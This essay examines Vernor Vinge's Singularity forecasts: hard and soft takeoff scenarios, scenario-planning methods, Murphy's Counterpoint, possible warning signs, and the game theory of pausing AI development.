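Much of the inconsistency comes from how fast a takeoff he had in mind. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) said that a hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. He called it "quite possibly beyond any rational planning". In his USENIX talk that April, he had said that a soft takeoff might leave time to plan and to "create good feeling with the new entities".

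He compared the start of a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake, which is less discouraging than he seems to have intended. Seismologists can't predict the day of an earthquake, but engineers know how to make a building more likely to stay up, and a city can require builders to do it decades in advance. Similarly, people couldn't rely on watching a hard takeoff and responding to it, but they could take precautions beforehand. However, engineers learned what works partly by examining buildings that fell down, and planners for a hard takeoff would have to get it right without that experience.

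### Vinge's bets

"For planning purposes", Vinge divided the future into three possibilities in the message that Hanson forwarded to the list in September 1998. There might be no Singularity, or none that people could recognise. There might be a hard takeoff, or there might be a soft one. He thought each could come about in many ways, and he ranked some of them as if he were betting, which he called "really foolish". The message, one of those from Finney and colleagues, gives the time of the bets to the second, on the morning of 15 September:

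1. a very hard takeoff through "fine-grained" distributed systems, in which huge numbers of small networked computers are built into ordinary objects;
2. no Singularity, because programmers never get beyond software engineering and complexity defeats them;
3. intelligence amplification, tied with Stock's Metaman, the superorganism of people and machines.

In a later essay for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, quoted by Gizmodo, Vinge gave two reasons for taking a hard takeoff so seriously: the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm, and the rise of early humans, who changed their surroundings far faster than other animals could. He told Orban that the worm had reached nearly every vulnerable machine in the world within about twenty minutes. But Slammer was a finished program that copied itself to computers with the same flaw, and it did not become more intelligent as it spread.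 Its speed suggests that a superhuman program could spread in an afternoon, but not that one could develop that quickly.

The two outcomes Vinge considers most likely, a very hard takeoff and no Singularity, call for nearly opposite plans. For example, paying into a pension makes sense for someone who expects no Singularity, but there is little reason to do so if a very hard takeoff is expected in the next few years.

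A planner also can't decide where to put her effort from a ranking by likelihood alone. Suppose a hard takeoff has a 40 per cent chance and a soft one a 20 per cent chance. Suppose also that a year of her work would raise the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point in a hard takeoff, but by five points in a soft one, because there would be time to use the results. Work on the hard takeoff then adds 0.4 × 1, or 0.4 points, and work on the soft one adds 0.2 × 5, or 1 point. She should prepare for the soft takeoff even though it is half as likely.

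She might also be able to make a soft takeoff more likely. In his September 2005 talk, Vinge suggested trying for one, and since he thought bans were futile, he put his hope in intelligence amplification. It might not slow the transition, but it could help researchers keep up as events approached the runaway, so that somebody would be giving the matter "thoughtful consideration" then. His friend Mike Gannis raised the worry about evolved aggression that Vinge had already admitted in 1993. Gannis said that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first.

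Because nobody could ban secret military research, Vinge proposed that governments encourage public research and that as many people as possible benefit from it. This makes a small elite less likely, but it also gives more people the means to do harm.

In the April talk, Vinge had described his method in more general terms, telling an audience of computer professionals not to trust any extrapolated trend, "however sophisticated", or any single grand projection. He advised them to work out several credible scenarios, watch for symptoms that one was coming true, and be ready to take advantage of it or perhaps prevent it. He admitted that no set of scenarios covers every surprise, but thought the approach more flexible than "betting the farm on one vision".

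In "The Machines Stop", a scenario from that talk that doesn't involve superhuman minds, a common cause such as an electromagnetic pulse destroys the semiconductors on which nearly everything now depends. Vinge suggested encouraging hobbyists who build things without semiconductors. He thought this might save civilisation, though not a large number of lives. The plan doesn't need a precise forecast, because supporting a few radio enthusiasts costs so little that even a very small chance of disaster justifies it.

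### Porter's matrix

In his commentary, Mitchell Porter proposed a more systematic approach than writing a handful of scenarios. He suggested collecting all the accounts of the Singularity, including those in which it never happens, and identifying the assumptions on which they differ. Each assumption answers a question, and each question becomes one axis of a "scenario matrix". Every existing scenario then has a cell in the matrix, and an empty cell represents a kind of scenario that nobody has developed yet.

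In his coin-flipping message of 20 September, Porter asked whether a "big win" in intelligence would follow the first uploads or human-level machines, and whether Bostrom was right to expect a singleton, a power with no external competition.

| | A singleton forms | Several powers compete |
|---|---|---|
| **A big win awaits the first** | One project pulls far ahead and stays there. The values it gives its machine matter most. | Several projects make the jump at nearly the same time. Agreements they reached beforehand matter most. |
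| **No big win** | A government or alliance gradually gains control. Voters and rivals have time to influence it. | Many minds and firms improve together. Property, contracts and ordinary law matter most. |

The table shows which plans depend on which assumptions. Hanson's advice to own assets besides one's ability to work suits the bottom right cell, but it would be of little use in the top left if the winning project ignored property rights. Careful testing before anyone switches on the first machine looks worthwhile in all four cells, though it matters most in the top row.

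A full matrix soon becomes unmanageable. Porter's message raises eight yes-or-no questions, though he settled only seven by coin toss, and eight questions give 2⁸, or 256, cells. Some cells are contradictory, because a superintelligence can't both raise people to its own level and leave them entirely alone, but removing those still leaves 192.

Vinge replied that planners often do better with three or four scenarios and a few wild cards, but he found the "spreadsheet" attractive for something like the Singularity. He added that a science-fiction writer could find stories in almost every cell. A planner, however, can't prepare for 192 futures and must decide which to ignore. The matrix doesn't help her choose, because it lists absurd and likely combinations without distinguishing between them.

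Porter also wanted to see "transhumanist world models", which would include uploading and nanotechnology along with population and the economy. He thought one could even model how minds improve themselves by assuming some relation between the difficulty of each improvement and the resources available. Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about that relation. Porter acknowledged the problem by quoting a programmer's proverb, "Garbage In, Garbage Out".

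### Thinking early

Broderick's book *The Spike*, published in Australia in 1997, was by his own later account the first book-length treatment of the technological Singularity. In his commentary the following year, he wrote that the subject called for "hard thinking and public dialogue" instead of reverence. He saw a paradox in avoiding it, because people who put off thinking about the path to the Spike as too frightening or too silly would lose the chance to keep their hands on the reins. He noted that even this metaphor was left over from the age of horses.

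Broderick later sounded less hopeful, writing in 2012 that accelerating change would leave no "knowable Chernobyl or Fukushima Daiichi to deplore in advance". If that's right, people can't design a safeguard against a particular accident. They can still train rescue workers, keep good records and decide who has the authority to shut something down, measures that would have helped at both power stations.

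David Collingridge had described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Suppose it costs £1 million to prevent a problem now and £100 million to fix it in ten years. If the problem has a one-in-twenty chance of appearing, waiting costs £5 million on average, so it is better to act now. If the chance is one in two hundred, waiting costs £500,000 on average, so it is better to wait. The two choices cost the same when the chance is one in a hundred. Broderick's plea is strongest for problems that people can describe well enough to judge roughly whether the chance is above or below that level, and for problems that no amount of money could fix later.

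### If it doesn't happen

In a February 2007 talk for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes thinking on a scale of thousands of years, Vinge also advised scenario planners to consider the possibility that the Singularity wouldn't happen. He still regarded it as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, but pointed out that without it, plans that looked more than fifty years ahead "could have great practical importance".

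In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge says the Singularity could plausibly fail to happen because nobody ever learns to "do the software". In this scenario, larger and larger projects fail until no amount of money can disguise the failures. Customers stop buying faster computers because they can't use them properly, so manufacturers slow down, and research that needs better computers stagnates. Vinge calls this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictures elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes, asking where the Singularity is.

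Vinge then sketched three longer futures. In one, the great powers return to the nuclear stand-off of the cold war and eventually use their weapons. In the "Golden Age", population falls peacefully, living standards rise everywhere, and civilisation lasts for tens of thousands of years. In the "Wheel of Time", disasters repeatedly knock civilisation down, and it recovers each time. Vinge found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age.

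Vinge wanted research into longer lives, because someone who expects to be alive in 500 years has a personal reason to care what the world will be like then. He also wanted self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, and urged people to reject any large programme of human space flight that didn't aim to cut launch costs at least tenfold. The Long Now Foundation (2007) summarised his main concern as being that humanity is running only one experiment. Doctors learn which habits are dangerous by following thousands of people who live differently. Nobody can compare thousands of civilisations in this way, but Vinge hoped that scattered settlements might one day make it possible if they exchanged their histories by radio.

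Some of this would be useful even if the Singularity did happen. Vinge thought space settlement would probably matter then too, though "embedded in inconceivabilities". In his 2010 talk to a conference on applications of AI, he argued that posthumans would have a reason to keep ordinary people around. Disasters can happen to any kind of being, and humans, who can survive without chip factories, would be "the all-purpose backup". Whether or not this would persuade posthumans, it is another prediction about minds that he had said could not be predicted.

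### Murphy's Counterpoint

The Age of Failed Dreams is what Murphy's Counterpoint, the idea that software improves only with the logarithm of hardware, would look like. Vinge repeated the idea in both of his 2005 talks. In symbols, the most that software can achieve is

E = a log C

where C is the power of the hardware and a is a constant. Every doubling of C adds the same fixed amount to E.

Vinge called his own statement of Murphy's Counterpoint "a bungle" because he hadn't said how to measure the effectiveness of software. The choice of measure matters a great deal. Chess programs' ratings have roughly followed his logarithmic formula, since each doubling of speed has tended to add a similar number of points. If each doubling adds 60 points, ten doublings add 600, and by Elo's formula the faster program should score about 97 per cent against the slower one. Chess computers followed something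 like Murphy's Counterpoint and still overtook the world champion. A logarithm grows slowly but has no ceiling, and a program may need only a few more steps to get ahead of people.

Murphy's Counterpoint does badly if one measures software by the length of the tasks it can complete. By Jack Clark's figures, this length rose from 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, an increase of three and a half minutes. If computing power grew by a similar factor each year, the formula would predict the same increase every year after that, giving seven and a half minutes in 2024 and eleven in 2025. Clark's figures are 40 minutes for 2024 and 6 hours for 2025.

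This falls short of a refutation, because the formula sets only an upper limit on what software could do, and early systems may have been far below it. If so, better methods could bring rapid gains for some years before the limit mattered. But by 2026, a planner who had bet on Vinge's second scenario would have had good reason to change her bet.

### Signs and dates

Vinge made two forecasts about timing in his 1993 essay. The first proved too early, and the second is still open. He believed that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, but by March 2023 nobody had made a machine that surpassed people "in every intellectual and creative dimension", as he later put it. He also said that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He kept those dates in 2010, when his friends were asking him, "So Vernor, are we on schedule?" He died in 2024, and as of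 October 2026 the window has about four years left.

Even in 2031, people may disagree about whether Vinge was right, because by his later definition a machine that is far better than any mathematician but worse than an average novelist doesn't count.

In 2010, Vinge was asked whether anyone knew more about the world after the Singularity, and he said no. He thought people might know more about the period leading up to it, and the signs he had been suggesting since 1993 all concern that period.

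A sign is informative only if it is more likely in one scenario than in the other. Suppose someone thinks the Singularity and software getting stuck are equally likely. If spectacular project failures have a 90 per cent chance of happening when software is stuck and an 80 per cent chance when it isn't, seeing them should raise her estimate that software is stuck only from 50 per cent to 53. A sign with an 80 per cent chance of appearing when the Singularity is coming and a 10 per cent chance when it isn't should raise her estimate that the Singularity is coming from 50 per cent to 89.

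For this reason, failed projects are a weak sign, and Vinge said that some would happen in either case. Projects have continued to fail. IEEE Spectrum's *Trillions Spent and Big Software Projects Are Still Failing* (2025) recalls the hundreds of failures its author has covered since 2005. Robert Charette, quoted by the blogger Jim Nielsen, writes that global IT spending rose from $1.7 trillion to $5.6 trillion over those two decades, after inflation, while success rates did not markedly improve. An earlier review, IEEE Spectrum's *Lessons From a Decade of IT Failures*, found it impossible to say whether failures had become more frequent, though their combined consequences seemed worse.

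In the Age of Failed Dreams, customers lose interest in better hardware because they can't make use of it. A threefold rise in spending doesn't seem to fit that scenario, even if much of the money went to services and repairs.

Vinge thought a better sign was the turn to biological methods for large systems. In his reply to More, he said he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if such systems depended on deterministic "software engineering". He thought the most powerful systems might adopt biological methods by some time between 2008 and 2013. In 2012 a neural network trained on more than a million labelled photographs won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and researchers in other fields soon took up similar methods.

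In his USENIX talk, Vinge had also expected "Mongo Projects", very large systems that people badly wanted but couldn't specify, although they were sure they would recognise success when they saw it. Programming them would be an exercise in evolution, embryology, training or sociology. The results would waste far more computing power than the worst programmers of 2005 did, and the source of the waste would be hard to find. This describes the training of today's leading AI systems fairly well. Engineers can't write down the rules for a good answer, so they let people or other programs judge the answers and use enormous amounts of computation to adjust the network.

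Vinge also expected conventional methods to survive for programs that engineers could specify, and they have. A payroll program still follows rules that people can read, even if an AI wrote them. The sign has appeared much as Vinge described it, but he was guessing when he linked it to the Singularity, as part of what he called "more-than-usually-errant speculation". Trained systems have overcome the limits of hand-written software in many fields. This removes one reason to expect failure, but it doesn't show how much further the method will go.

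Lasting technological unemployment is harder to recognise. In his 1993 essay, Vinge expected automation to take over increasingly high-level work until only a small elite did anything truly productive. In 1998 he added that jobs moving to another part of the economy wouldn't count. If companies stopped hiring young programmers, one would therefore still have to follow the people they didn't hire for several years to see whether they found other work. High interest rates or a fall in demand could also explain the missing jobs, and a comparison with older programmers at the same companies would rule out only some of the alternatives.

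Vinge's most frequent advice for planning was to watch for symptoms, such as lasting unemployment. Economists might not be confident that unemployment was lasting until several years after it began. That delay is acceptable in a soft takeoff. But a hard takeoff, the scenario Vinge ranked first, has no obvious precursors as he defined it in 2005, so someone who waits for signs will get no warning.

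### Whether anyone can hold back

All these plans would be easier if people could slow down when a sign appeared, but Vinge had argued in 1993 that competition would prevent this. When Orban asked about a backlash against AI, Vinge said that attempts to suppress a technology almost always fail and leave it to the military or some other elite. The planning, he said, then falls to self-appointed experts, "who are often self-selected for incompetence". He preferred to rely on the hundreds of millions of people already connected to the internet, most of whom he thought meant well.

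Attempts to restrain potentially dangerous research have had mixed results. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and researchers generally observed it until a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety guidelines the following year. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. In March 2023, an open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and no leading laboratory publicly agreed to do so.

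A laboratory may still stop by itself for a while. Suppose a company that is six months ahead of its rivals finds a dangerous fault in its newest model and halts training for two weeks. It restarts five and a half months ahead, and it may have avoided an expensive accident. If it stops for a year, its nearest rival will be six months ahead of it. Short pauses are therefore poor evidence against Vinge, since even in a race a leader can pause briefly without losing its lead. A company that kept training halted while a rival overtook it would be better evidence.

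Rivals who pause together keep their relative positions, but each has a reason to cheat. Suppose two laboratories each gain 3 if both pause and 1 if neither does. If only one pauses, it gains nothing and the other gains 4. Each does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and gain 1 instead of 3. If breaking an agreement to pause carries a penalty of 2, and someone can detect every breach, a laboratory that cheats while its partner pauses ends up with 2 instead of the 3 it would gain by pausing.

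The payoffs also hold only if winning is worth something. If both laboratories believed that a machine built in a hurry would probably kill its makers along with everyone else, neither would want to finish first, and both would hold back without the threat of a penalty. Vinge expected even governments "in deadly fear" to go ahead. He may have been right, because restraint would require each government to believe in the danger and to believe that its rivals did too.

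Otherwise the rivals need inspectors. A laboratory that makes biological weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines, which helped the Soviet Union hide its programme. Training a leading AI system in 2026 takes a very large data centre that uses an unusual amount of electricity, so inspectors would have a better chance of finding it. They could lose that advantage if researchers learned to train equally powerful systems in an ordinary office building.
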